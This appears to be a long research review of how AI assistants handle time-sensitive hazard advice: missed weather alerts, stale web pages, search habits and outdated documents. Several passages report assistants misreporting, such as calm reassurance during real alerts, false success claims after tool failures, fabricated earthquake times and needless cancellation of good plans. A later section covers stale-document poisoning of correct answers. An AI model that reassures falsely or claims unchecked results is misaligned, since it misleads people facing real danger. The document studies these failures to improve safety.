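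The test measures how often a model notices that the user is breaking the rule and changes its advice. The average across 13 models was 30.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored highest at 84.9%, followed by Kimi K3 at 47.8%. GPT-5.5 scored 36.6%. The models answered 92.4% of direct questions about elapsed time correctly, so arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle. In a separate set of 33 scenarios, models still missed the violation in 62.1% of the cases where they had given the right elapsed time.

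Claude Opus 5 also warned needlessly in 7% of the cases where the user was within the rule, compared with 2% on average. That seems a small drawback given how many more violations it caught. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because AI judges assigned the labels, and a human checker agreed with them only moderately on the main set.

The time stamps in these conversations probably make the models look better than they would in ordinary use. According to *Before You Continue*, widely used chat products do not seem to attach a time to each message, and give the model at most the current date or time. When the researchers removed the stamps but left the current time in the system prompt and the time of the earlier event in the conversation, the models caught 18.6% of violations, down from 36.1%. With no times at all, models asked how long it had been in only 3.7% of the cases that called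 for it. An assistant could likewise fail to notice that an hour has passed when a walker checks for alerts at ten o'clock and asks at eleven what to pack.

The other study, *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested conversations in which a user returned 30 or 120 days after the date of a booked appointment and asked how to plan the evening. In 116 of 346 answers, the model wrote in its reasoning that the date had passed but still treated the appointment as upcoming in its answer. Versions of the same model differed greatly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made this error in 58 of 87 answers, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made it in none of 84.

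A simple change to the prompt also removed the problem. When the software added a statement that the appointment date had passed, no model treated the appointment as upcoming. The conversations were synthetic, in Chinese and about appointments, but the change is easy enough to try with hazards. Software could add "this tide time was for yesterday" next to an old result instead of leaving the model to compare two dates.

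### Advice that expires before the trip

Even if an assistant checks properly and gives the right advice, that advice can be wrong by the time the user sets out. In an example from *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026), a user asks at 13:05 where to have dinner at 20:30, and the assistant picks a good restaurant. At 18:40, the grid operator announces a power cut at the substation that supplies the restaurant's district.

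They show that there is a limit to what fresh information can guarantee. Written with the half-life h from the earlier formula, it is:

chance that a fact still holds at the time of the trip ≤ exp(−(ln 2 / h) × time between advice and trip)

If a trail report has a half-life of 12 hours and a walker asks about the trail at 8 p.m., the report has at most a 50% chance of still being accurate when they set out at 8 a.m., even if the assistant read it as soon as it was published. In a storm, that maximum may be much lower. Only news that arrives after the advice can reduce this risk.

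To test how models handle such news, the researchers invented 128 plans for dinners, rail journeys, day hikes and shop pickups, along with notices published between the decision and the activity. The correct response was to change half of the plans and keep the rest. Without the notices, every model was right exactly half of the time, as the design guarantees. When the models saw a notice that spoiled the plan, they changed the plan in 91% to 100% of cases.

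The harder task was to leave good plans alone. When the models were given only notices that were related to a plan but didn't spoil it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept every plan, Qwen3-235B kept 41% and Ministral 8B kept 19%. Both Qwen3-235B and Ministral 8B dropped every plan whose disruption would be over before the activity began, apparently because they reacted to the announcement without checking its times. On a separate set of 75 plans, GPT-6.1 Sol made no errors even when it was given every notice published in the meantime. For a walker, dropping a good plan usually means losing a day out, which is much less serious than walking into a flood, but people will soon stop using an assistant that cancels four good trips in five.

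Matching notices to the plans they affected was also difficult. Searching for the name of the chosen option found only 25% of the notices that mattered. This rose to 92% when a model listed in advance the events that would spoil the plan, including trouble at places the plan depended on indirectly. Similarly, a hiking assistant would need to watch for notices about a dam upstream, even though they may not mention the trail.

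### Real users and real hazards

These figures don't measure how often people come to harm. The researchers chose how many plans would fail and how many users would break a rule, so a model that misses 70% of violations in a test doesn't mislead 70% of its users. To estimate harm from these results, we would need to know how often people ask such questions, how often conditions change before they set out, and how many follow the answer without checking signs, the sky or another website.

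The conversations are also tidier than real ones. Models and researchers wrote them and nearly always included the facts needed to reach the right answer, whereas a real user may not name the beach or say when they plan to go. *Before You Continue* and TicToc score a single reply, so they don't test how a model handles a follow-up such as "Are you sure that's today's tide?" Deployed products add their own instructions, memory and search methods, which can make answers better or worse.

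The simulations are also easier to handle than real hazards. In TicToc, the test stops once the model decides to call a tool, so the result doesn't depend on whether a real tide gauge would have been working. Merimi and colleagues' notices are all true and state when each disruption starts and ends, whereas the end time of a real flood warning may change.

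## A replay experiment: what an assistant says when it cannot see a weather alert

Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, used US National Weather Service alerts to test what an assistant tells people while a real warning is in force, which invented conversations can't show. He recorded each alert as the agency issued it, along with the weather at the time. He then asked an assistant for advice about the same places, sometimes showing it the alerts and sometimes hiding them. The assistant ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model one generation older than Sonnet 5.5, and the main test took place on 23 October 2026.

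The study began with an incident in Tucson, Arizona. Fadurudeen, an independent researcher, had built a weather assistant called Stormwise and was comparing it with a cut-down version that knew only the season and the current conditions. During a flash flood warning, the cut-down version stated there were no active alerts, although the weather service had issued two. He wanted to know how often this error would happen.

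### How the experiment worked

Stormwise is software that gives people advice on preparing for severe weather. When a user names a place, the software fetches current conditions from Open-Meteo and active alerts from the National Weather Service. It passes both to the model, which must fill in a form with the main concern, a severity from "none" to "extreme", a list of steps to take and its reasoning. The model receives only the main facts of each alert, such as its name, severity, area and headline, not its full text or official instructions.

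The software always looks for alerts, so the model can't skip the check. Skipping is a common failure in systems that leave the choice to the model. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 tasks that needed a tool and 250 that didn't. On the tasks that needed one, the best model, xAI's Grok-4.3, called the tool and used its result properly in 86%, skipped the tool in 12%, and ignored the result in only 2%. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B also had the opposite problem, calling tools in 78% of the tasks that didn't need them.

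To collect alerts, Fadurudeen's program polled 61 American cities and six foreign ones every ten minutes between 19 and 23 October. He built 117 cases from the results:

- 69 cases had at least one active alert. The largest groups were coastal hazards (21), floods (13) and air quality (11).
- 32 cases, the controls, were American places with no active alert.
- 16 cases were foreign places that the National Weather Service doesn't cover, where an honest assistant should say that it has no alert information.

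He put every case through five versions of the assistant.

| Version | Sees the alerts | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Full product | Yes | Stormwise's own |
| Alerts with neutral prompt | Yes | Short and neutral |
| Blind | No | The same neutral prompt |
| Blind with disclosure | No | The neutral prompt, plus an instruction to say that it cannot see live alerts and to point to official sources |
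| Bare model | No | None, only the question "What should I do to prepare in" a named place |

The neutral prompt left out the instruction for what to do when there are no alerts. Fadurudeen also removed the phrase "no active alerts right now", an example in the product's form, because a model that couldn't see alerts might copy it. The blind version still received the current weather. Its only difference from the version with alerts and a neutral prompt was the missing alerts, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the alerts.

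Fadurudeen read all 342 replies to the alert cases himself, with the version names hidden, and sorted them into seven categories. He counted a reply as explicit false reassurance if it denied that an alert existed, and as implicit false reassurance if it denied that there was any hazard or threat. Replies that named the alert but played it down had their own category, as did replies about the wrong hazard.

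### Advice during real alerts

| Version | False reassurance | Played down the alert | Wrong hazard | Disclosed the blind spot | Engaged correctly | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full product (66 replies) | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 58 | 1 |
| Alerts with neutral prompt (69) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 65 | 1 |
| Blind (69) | 26 | 7 | 19 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Blind with disclosure (69) | 31 | 3 | 13 | 12 | 9 | 1 |
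| Bare model (69) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 69 |

With the same prompt, the assistant gave false reassurance in 38% of cases without the alerts and in none with them. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, because the alerts removed false reassurance in 26 cases and introduced it in none. The true rate with alerts may still be above zero, since 66 replies without false reassurance are compatible with a rate of up to about 5.5%.

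The full product has only 66 replies because three calls returned nothing. When Fadurudeen reran the failed cases, the replies nearly filled the 500 tokens (word fragments) that the software allowed, so the original calls had probably hit that limit. This failure is most likely when several alerts are active and there is more to explain, which is also when a user most needs an answer.

All of the false reassurance was implicit. The model described conditions as calm or unremarkable, or said there was no immediate threat, but never stated that no alert existed, which the cut-down version had done in Tucson. Removing the example phrase from the form may explain the difference. The model also had real weather data to describe. It could accurately report a dry, still afternoon in a city under an air quality alert, because temperature and wind readings don't show smoke or pollution.

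For a user, "no immediate threat" is hardly better than "no alerts", and it is harder to detect. A program can compare a claim about official alerts with the official list, but it has little to match when an answer only sounds calm. Fadurudeen first tried to detect false reassurance with a program that searched for telltale wording, but it missed 53 of the 57 cases he later found by reading.

### The instruction to disclose

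The version with the disclosure instruction gave false reassurance in 31 cases, five more than the blind version without it, but this doesn't show that the instruction made things worse. Both versions gave false reassurance in 17 cases, only the version without the instruction did in 9, and only the version with it did in 14. If the instruction had no effect, the 23 cases where the versions differed would split like coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 9 would come up about 40% of the time.

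A rough calculation from the same counts gives a range for the true effect, from a fall of 6 percentage points to a rise of 21. So the instruction may help a little, but it is unlikely to halve the problem.

The instruction had some effect, since 12 replies disclosed the blind spot and none had before. But the other 57 didn't, although the prompt required disclosure every time. Fadurudeen also counted any reply that disclosed the blind spot as a disclosure, even if it went on to reassure the user, so the true number of reassuring replies from this version could be higher than 31.

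The one-sentence instruction doesn't work, but two earlier measurements suggested that it did. In a pilot with 16 cases, the assistant gave no false reassurance when it had the instruction, though a sample that small can't rule out a rate of 19%. Later, the word-matching program measured a rate of 22% without the instruction and 6% with it.

The bare model's zero for false reassurance is also misleading, because the model gave no advice about the place. In all 69 cases, when asked how to prepare in a named city, it asked what the user was preparing for. That question is sensible, but a person under a flash flood warning may be asking for help because they don't know what to prepare for. The test stopped after one reply, so it doesn't show what the model would have said next.

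### Alarms on quiet days

An assistant could avoid all false reassurance by treating every day as dangerous. The 32 controls test for this by having the model choose a severity for places with no active alert.

| Version | "None" | "Minor" | "Moderate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full product | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Alerts with neutral prompt | 4 | 27 | 1 |
| Blind | 1 | 16 | 15 |
| Blind with disclosure | 0 | 17 | 15 |

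The version with alerts and a neutral prompt gave a severity above "none" in 87.5% of the controls, but "moderate" or higher in only 3.1%, a single case. Counting only "moderate" or higher as a false alarm seems closer to what matters, because the OASIS alert standard defines "Minor" as "minimal to no known threat to life or property", and a user would lose little by hearing that word on a quiet day. The versions that could not see alerts did much worse by this measure, answering "moderate" in 47% of the controls.

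When it could not see alerts, the assistant sounded calm for more than a third of the places with an alert and raised a moderate alarm for nearly half of those without one. Users could therefore learn very little from its tone about whether a warning was in force.

The full product's perfect score also needs careful interpretation, because the scoring treats an empty list of alerts as if there were no hazard. An assistant that answered "none" whenever the list was empty would get full marks here, even though it would also answer "none" in the minutes just before a flash flood warning.

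Fadurudeen then tried to find out why the full product did so much better than the neutral prompt when both had the same alerts. He suspected the sentence about the empty case, which told the model to say plainly and briefly that there were no alerts and not to invent urgency. He registered this prediction in advance and ran all 117 cases again with two more versions:

- Adding the sentence to the neutral prompt cut the alarms from 28 of the 32 controls to 10.
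- Removing it from the full product raised the alarms from none to one.

The sentence prevents most of the alarms when the prompt contains little else, but it makes little difference in the full product. Something else in the product's prompt or form must have a similar effect, and the experiment doesn't identify it. The longer prompt also helped during real alerts. The model's severity rating matched the official one in 87% of cases with the full product and 53% with the neutral prompt.

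### Test alerts taken as real

An earlier version of the data included ten tsunami cases, all of which turned out to be tests. The National Weather Service regularly sends messages with the status "Test", which recipients should disregard. Fadurudeen noticed only because one of the model's replies described an alert as a test that didn't apply. He removed all ten cases, but the Stormwise software still didn't check the status field, so it could have shown a user a test as a real warning.

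The same mistake has reached the public before. On the morning of 6 February 2018, people along the US East Coast, the Gulf of Mexico and the Caribbean received false tsunami warnings on their phones. NPR (2018) reported that the National Weather Service had sent a routine test and at least one private company had passed it on as real. AccuWeather, which sent some of the notifications, said that the header contained the word "TEST" but that its computers read codes for a real warning. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tsunami alert startles Jersey Shore, East and Gulf Coasts* (2018), the Weather Service replied that its investigation had confirmed the message was coded as a test.

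Whoever was right, software that reads both an alert's codes and its text is more likely to detect when they conflict. A language model can do this, as the one in Stormwise did, but it is safer to discard test alerts before they reach the model.

### How much the labels and the sample matter

The labels are the study's most obvious weakness. Fadurudeen was the only rater, and he had built the product he was rating and entered it in a hackathon with prize money. He hid the version names while he read, but he could still tell that a reply quoting a warning came from a version that had received it.

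He also changed the labels after seeing some results. He first sorted 108 replies by whether they gave false reassurance, and judged that six of the full product's 66 replies did. When he reread those six, he found that they had all named the alert or hazard, though some had played it down and others had dealt with it properly. He then wrote the seven categories and applied them to every reply, which lowered the product's false reassurance rate from 9.1% to zero. He reports all of this, and the new categories seem reasonable, but a second rater might have classified some replies differently.

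If replies that played down the alert also count as false reassurance, the published counts give a rate of 5% for the full product and 48% for the blind version. If replies about the wrong hazard count too, the rates are 11% and 75%. The full product's rate is no longer zero under these broader definitions, but the gap between the two versions remains large.

The sample is a bigger problem for applying the figures elsewhere. It covers less than five days in late October, and the computer collecting the alerts was asleep for 77% of that time, so short warnings, such as those for flash floods and tornadoes, could begin and end unrecorded. The 69 cases also come from only 59 separate events. None had the official severity "Extreme", and there were almost no tornado, hurricane, heat or wildfire alerts. An assistant that cannot see alerts might do better in a hurricane, when the current weather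 makes the danger clear, or worse in a flash flood, when the rain is falling upstream.

Researchers can probably reconstruct some cases that went unrecorded at the time, though Fadurudeen writes that nobody can. The National Weather Service keeps the past seven days of alerts on its public data service and refers people to the National Centers for Environmental Information for an official archive. A larger study could draw on past tornado and hurricane seasons if researchers could also recover the weather readings for each moment.

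The study doesn't score the advice itself either. A reply that "engages correctly" with a flood warning might still recommend a bad route. A low rate of false reassurance is therefore a minimum requirement for a safe assistant, and the quality of its advice still needs testing.

### When a transparency instruction helps

Another test from the same autumn gave a much more hopeful result for instructions. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, wrote 100 tasks in which the model could see that a tool had already failed, for example because a web page had timed out or an attachment was missing. Six models answered every task twice under each of three prompts, and people rated all 3,600 replies. A "false success" was an unsupported claim that the model had completed the task, or had done or checked something that the failure made impossible.

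One prompt asked only for an accurate and helpful reply. Another added a transparency instruction, which told the model not to claim anything it hadn't done or seen and to explain the limitation. The last required a report with four labelled parts: status, evidence, limitation and next action.

| | Ordinary prompt | Transparency instruction | Four-part report |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success, all six models | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
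| False success, Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| False success, GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| False success, Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |
| Useful replies, all six models | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

Zhu and colleagues' instruction more than halved false success overall, whereas Fadurudeen's had no clear effect on false reassurance. This may be partly because the two studies count different things. A model that writes "conditions are calm, with light winds" hasn't claimed to have checked for alerts, and the weather data it was given support the sentence. Zhu and colleagues' test would probably not count that as a false success, but it is false reassurance if a flood warning is in force.

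The pressure on the model also differed. In some of Zhu and colleagues' tasks, users demanded a definite choice or asked the model to hide the failure, and most errors occurred in those tasks. In the first three models they tested, false success reached 85% on the forced choices but was close to zero when the user simply asked. The instruction therefore mainly helped models resist pressure from users. Users did not pressure Stormwise, but the blind version still gave false reassurance in 38% of cases.

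It is probably much easier for an assistant to be honest when it can see that a tool has failed. The best evidence comes from *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026), which tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on eight kinds of tool failure and recorded how often it made up an answer, passed on unusable data or gave a false excuse. Under the main prompt, the model did none of these when the tool returned an error. It did at least one of them in 19% of cases when the tool reported success but returned outdated or expired data, and in 45% when the value was blacked out. An assistant that cannot see a weather alert gets even less warning, because nothing in its data shows that anything is missing.

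That explains the blind version better than the one with the disclosure instruction, which told the model that it couldn't see alerts. The form may have been the obstacle, because it had boxes for a concern, a severity and steps to take, but none for what the assistant hadn't checked. Sethi and colleagues gave the model a place to report failure, a line before each answer stating whether it had retrieved a usable value, and the share of dishonest replies fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Telling it to check the data, without adding the line, left the share at 6.5%. The four-part report in Zhu and colleagues' test may work for the same reason, although that prompt changed several things at once.

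The weather data may also have drawn the model's attention away from what was missing. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) asked models questions after deleting every passage containing the answer. Placing a mild warning above the remaining, irrelevant passages barely increased how often Claude Haiku 4.5 and a small Qwen model said they didn't know. Removing the passages and stating that the search had found nothing reliable worked far better. A disclosure instruction above a page of calm weather readings closely resembles the mild warning.

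Newer models may need a different approach. In the same test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly ignored the message from the search tool and answered from memory. They said they didn't know in only 3% of cases, compared with 17% when the system prompt included an instruction to say so if they had no evidence. Their memory was often good enough for encyclopedia questions, but it would be no use for questions about current warnings.

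These comparisons involve different models, tasks and scoring, so they can't show why the instruction failed in Stormwise. Adding an "alerts checked: yes or no" box to the Stormwise form and repeating the 69 cases would be a cheap way to find out, since the original study cost its author about $7 in model calls.

### "No alert found" and "alerts not checked"

Fadurudeen recommends that an assistant distinguish "no alert found" from "alerts not checked" and tell the user which one applies. A model can confuse the two because the text it reads contains no alert in either case, but the difference matters to somebody deciding whether to camp by a river.

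*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a proposed method for specifying how business assistants should behave, has the software label each piece of required evidence as found, searched for without a match, not retrieved because of an error, or stale. These labels are also useful for weather alerts, where they would support different statements once two further situations are added.

| What happened | What the assistant can truthfully say |
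|---|---|
| The check found an alert | What the alert says and when the authority issued it |
| The check worked and found nothing | "No active alerts for this area as of 14:05" |
| The check failed | "I tried to check for alerts and couldn't" |
| The last check is old | "There were no alerts at 10:00, and I haven't checked since" |
| The service doesn't cover the place | "I have no source of official alerts for this country" |
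| Nobody checked | "I haven't checked for alerts" |

Even a check that appears to work may have failed. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied commercial data services that return an empty list when they don't understand a request. One service for finding business contacts returned 28,417 people for the job level "vp" and none for "vice_president", with no error message. Twelve models used such services for ordinary tasks. When a request failed silently, the models detected the failure in only 12% of cases, and in 41% they told the user that the item requested didn't exist.

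A weather assistant could make the same mistake if it sent a county code in the wrong format and got back an empty list. Services can prevent much of this by checking requests automatically. Li and colleagues sent 111 faulty requests that broke a rule the service's software could check, such as a list of permitted values, and the services rejected all of them. When the rule appeared only in a written description, 44 of 61 faulty requests failed without returning an error.

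Tests should also reward assistants for checking, not just for answering correctly. *GroundEval* (2026) does this for questions about whether something happened, such as whether a company wrote a report after an incident. When the correct answer is "no", the assistant passes only if it also looked where the report would be. Fadurudeen's quiet-day score didn't require a check, so a blind assistant that guessed "none" would have passed.

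The software should also mark any gap explicitly in the text the model reads. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a document and a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The models often failed, but marking each gap with a placeholder improved their scores by 36% on average. Those models are old, and they had the complete document for comparison, which a weather assistant that cannot see an alert never has. Stormwise already marks one kind of gap. For a city outside the United States, it tells the model that the location is unsupported instead of passing it an empty list.

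## Measurements of deployed assistants: when they search and how old their pages are

Unlike Stormwise, general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude usually choose whether to search, and the page they then read may be a copy that is hours or days old. Users normally can't tell from the answer whether the assistant searched or how old the page was.

### How often assistants search

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The users obtained their chat histories under European data protection law, which lets people ask a company for a copy of their own data. ChatGPT had searched the web for about 6% of its replies and Claude for about 3%. These shares cover each user's whole history, and both assistants now search more often than they used to.

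Because people ask different assistants different things, the researchers also replayed the same 1,000 prompts through four models. Each prompt was the opening message of a ChatGPT conversation. ChatGPT had used search to answer 500 of them and had answered the other 500 without it. The table also gives the average factuality of the answers, which another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored from 1 to 5.

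| Model | Prompts it searched for | Factuality of those answers | Same prompts with search turned off | Prompts it chose not to search for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |

GPT-5.3-chat must have skipped searching on at least 360 prompts where ChatGPT had once searched. Claude Sonnet 4.6 must have searched on at least 325 prompts that ChatGPT had answered without searching. Two people who ask different assistants about the same beach could easily get one answer based on a search and one based on memory. The replay called the models directly through the companies' programming interfaces (APIs). The consumer apps add their own instructions, so they may search more or less often.

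In the donated conversations, ChatGPT searched much more often for travel questions than for health questions, and weather, shopping and events also had high search rates across the four assistants. This is encouraging for someone asking about a mountain road, but some hazard questions look like health questions. For example, the answer to "Is it all right to go for a run with mild asthma?" depends on today's air quality if there is a wildfire nearby, even though nothing in the wording indicates that a search is needed.

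### Changing the instructions

Developers tell models when to search, usually in the system prompt. People have extracted several of OpenAI's system prompts and published them online, so Amani and colleagues could test how much these instructions matter. They copied the search instructions from the system prompts of three OpenAI models and tested each model with all three versions, using the same 1,000 prompts as before.

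| Model | With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions | With GPT-4.1-mini's instructions | With o4-mini's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 searches | 145 | 169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 407 | 417 | 440 |
| o4-mini | 478 | 640 | 634 |

The instructions for o4-mini are the most strongly worded and include the line "Err on the side of over-browsing". GPT-5.3-chat searched only 29 more times when given them, while o4-mini searched 634 times with the same instructions. The choice of model mattered much more than the instructions, though o4-mini did search about a quarter less often with GPT-5.3-chat's version.

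Developers therefore shouldn't assume that a general instruction to search will make an assistant look for alerts. A narrow rule, such as "look up official alerts before answering any question about a beach", might work better, but nobody tested one in this experiment. GPT-5.3-chat's instructions require a search when an error could have serious consequences, but their examples, which include law, money, medicine and elections, don't mention physical danger. The experiment also covered only OpenAI models, two of them fairly old.

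### Why searching doesn't always help

Three of the four models gave more factual answers when they searched. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers became slightly less factual and relevant, though more complete. One likely reason is that it often searched when it could already answer the prompt. GPT-5.3-chat searched on few prompts, and its answers to those were poor without search, so searching could improve them more.

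That can't be the whole explanation, because Grok-4.3 searched nearly as often as Claude and still gained half a point. The companies' search systems also return different pages. Reddit and YouTube were among the most common sources in ChatGPT's and Grok's results but did not appear in Claude's. A Reddit post about a trail can be more detailed than the official page, but it may describe conditions from last spring.

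The scores are rough. When three people rated 30 answers, the judge's factuality score was within one point of their median on a five-point scale only 67% of the time. Claude's 0.12-point loss is therefore reasonable evidence that the 825 searches brought little benefit, but only weak evidence that they did harm.

All four models scored better on the prompts they chose not to search for, so their decisions about when to search seem to partly reflect whether they need to. This is less useful for hazards, because an answer about how to cross tidal sand can be accurate, complete and relevant, and still leave out a warning issued that afternoon.

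*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested models on questions they can't answer from memory, and Kale later updated the results with experiments from August 2026. The 288 questions covered facts such as who currently leads a company, and every answer had changed after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Each model could search up to twice.

GPT-5-mini searched on 87.5% of questions, the lowest share of any model, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched on 93.9%, the highest. Every answer given without a search was wrong, as were many given with one. Overall accuracy was 61% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 68% for GPT-5-mini and 71% for GPT-5.

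Kale also wrote a simple program that ran a Google search for each question and gave the model a summary of the top two results. The same models then got 85% to 91% right, which suggests the right answers weren't hard to find. Among the wrong answers from the built-in search, roughly 40% to 50% came from outdated, poor or insufficient sources, and a similar share came from badly worded searches. Models seldom misread a good source.

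Accuracy varies even more on questions that need several searches. *LIVENEWSBENCH* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) uses such questions about recent news and reports accuracies from about 10% to 90%, depending on the model, the search software and the number of searches allowed.

Search also made the models overconfident, even though they answered more questions correctly with it. On another 783 questions about older facts, Kale asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 1 and compared the ratings with how often it was right. With search, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.08 to 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.10 to 0.27 for GPT-5-mini.

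These search rates are probably higher than they would be for everyday safety questions, because Kale's questions used words such as "current", which hint that the answer may have changed.

### How old the pages are

A search helps with a changing hazard only if the assistant reads a recent version of the page. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, tested whether assistants do this between mid-September and mid-November 2026. They set up two test websites, put a code that no model could guess on each page, and recorded every request. They asked an assistant about a page, changed the page, and asked again after a delay. The code in the answer showed which version the assistant had used, and the server's records showed whether it had fetched the page again.

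They also used eight public counters whose values only go up, such as the number of the latest post on the forum Hacker News and the time stamp on the US Geological Survey's earthquake feed. These values show when a copy of a page was made, because a value that was correct at six in the morning must come from a copy made around six. The researchers asked for each value every 45 minutes for about three days. They recorded the true values every five minutes, and for Anthropic they used the fetch time that its API reports.

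| Company and model | Typical delay on the counters | Delay before a changed test page appeared in answers | After a test page had failed and recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Almost none | Not tested | Not tested |
| OpenAI, GPT-5-mini | About 1 hour | About 30 minutes, often longer | No new request for about 25 minutes, then often still reported the error |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 | About 8 hours | A day or more | Read the new page promptly, except after a "not found" error |
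| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 | About 11 hours | A day or more | Still reported the error up to about 11 hours later |

These delays would be harmless for a museum's opening hours, but they can be longer than an entire hazardous event. Eleven hours, for example, is nearly a full tidal cycle.

In every round, Google's tool failed to read the earthquake feed, but the model still answered. It apparently made up the times it gave, which matched the moment of the question except that the year was two to four years too early. The researchers excluded these answers from the results. On two other counters, failed fetches led to answers that were typically more than a day old. When Google's tool worked, it returned very recent data, but users couldn't tell from an answer whether it had worked.

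The method may also overstate the delay for obscure pages. The researchers asked about the same counters repeatedly, so the companies usually had a stored copy. A page that nobody has asked about recently is more likely to be fetched fresh. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all answered one customer's question from a page they had fetched for another customer. In an emergency, thousands of people may ask about the same official page, so assistants could be especially likely to answer from a stored copy of it.

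A test on 90 busy homepages supports this concern for Anthropic. The researchers asked about each page, waited 20 minutes and asked again. In 65% of the second answers, Anthropic's copy of the page was more than an hour old, so it must have existed before the first question. In 7%, it was more than a week old. The test couldn't show how old the other companies' copies were, because their answers included no fetch time and a wrong answer could have had causes other than an old copy.

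### Why publishing an update isn't enough

Websites can send a Cache-Control instruction with a page to set how long other software may reuse a copy. The setting "max-age=60" allows reuse for one minute, and "no-store" forbids keeping a copy. The earthquake feed allows reuse for one minute.

Chen and colleagues tried 19 settings on their own pages. OpenAI and xAI treated all of them alike. Anthropic did the same until 15 October 2026, but from 17 October it fetched "no-store" pages again for every question. It still reused pages with other settings, including "no-cache", which requires software to check for changes before each reuse.

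The new behavior didn't extend to every site. The US standards agency NIST publishes a new random number every minute and marks the page "no-store". In most rounds, Anthropic's assistant answered from a copy it had fetched on 24 October, more than ten days earlier, and the researchers could not tell why. So an agency that marks its tsunami page "no-store" can't be sure that people who ask an assistant will get the current message.

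An assistant can also keep reporting a page as broken after it has been fixed. The researchers made a page return an error, then repaired it and asked again. Anthropic's tool didn't try the page again during the test, which lasted about 11 hours, and its answers still described the page as broken. Official websites sometimes go down in an emergency because many people visit them at once. An assistant that tried to open a site during such an outage could report it as unavailable for the rest of the day, even if it was soon working again. This is still better than false reassurance, because the user learns that the check failed and can open the site.

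In the tests where a page had changed or recovered, about 60% of the later answers from OpenAI's tool described the old version, even though the tool had fetched the new one while handling the same question. Those answers also used about a third less input, as though the model had never received the new page. Chen and colleagues suspect that the tool answers from the copy it already has and saves the new one for the next question, but they couldn't see inside the tool to confirm this. If they are right, the first person to ask about a flood could miss a new warning that the second person would get.

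Some pages never reach the model, however recent they are. OpenAI's tool rejected 98% of the public XML files in the test, and Google's rejected many of them. XML is a common format for machine-readable data, and official alerts in the Common Alerting Protocol use it. An assistant whose tool rejects such a feed would have to find the information elsewhere.

The tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could not read content that loads through JavaScript, the code that runs inside a web browser. Many live maps and river gauges load their readings this way, so a person may see a red warning area where the assistant receives only the page's title and menu. Grok's tool also read only the first half megabyte of a page, without telling the user that it had stopped, so it could miss entries near the end of a long list of alerts.

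### Consumer apps and developer tools

The one-hour, eight-hour and eleven-hour delays all come from tests of APIs. For the consumer apps, a researcher typed questions by hand and checked only whether the app reused a page it had fetched minutes earlier. ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat reused the page in all three runs, even for a different person's account. DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched the page again every time.

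The apps didn't always match the APIs of the same company. Gemini's app reused pages for the same user, whereas Google's API fetched them again. The Grok app reused a page for the same user in only one run of three, whereas xAI's API always did. The Claude app reuses stored pages, but this study didn't measure for how long. Given the differences between apps and APIs, we can't conclude that it is typically 11 hours behind.

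Anthropic's behavior changed halfway through the study, which is another reason to treat the figures as a snapshot. The companies could improve the figures quickly, since nothing in the results suggests that fetching a fresh page is difficult.

Developers can already avoid some of the delay. Adding a random tag to the end of a web address made the tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI treat it as a new page and fetch it. Anthropic's API also reports when it fetched each page, and the latest version of its tool lets developers turn off stored copies. Developers who build a hazard assistant on that API should use both features. The researchers found no equivalent in OpenAI's or xAI's API.

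### When an old page overrides a correct answer

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested whether an outdated document would change a model's answer when the model was right without it. They collected 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had changed: 100 in law, 87 in medicine, 70 in the policies of online platforms and 60 in software. They first asked the model about each case without any document. When the answer was right, they asked again with a short statement of the old guidance, labelled with its year. They called the second answer "poisoned" if it was wrong.

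On the medical questions, a plainly labelled old document overturned 30% of the correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 37% of those from Qwen2.5 7B, two small open models. Adding an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's existing knowledge raised those shares to 66% and 75%.

With that instruction, larger models were not reliably safer. Llama 3.1 70B lost 91% of its correct medical answers but only 17% of its correct software answers. GPT-5.5 could answer at least 92% of the questions in each field correctly, yet one old document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers and 12 of its 46 correct legal answers.

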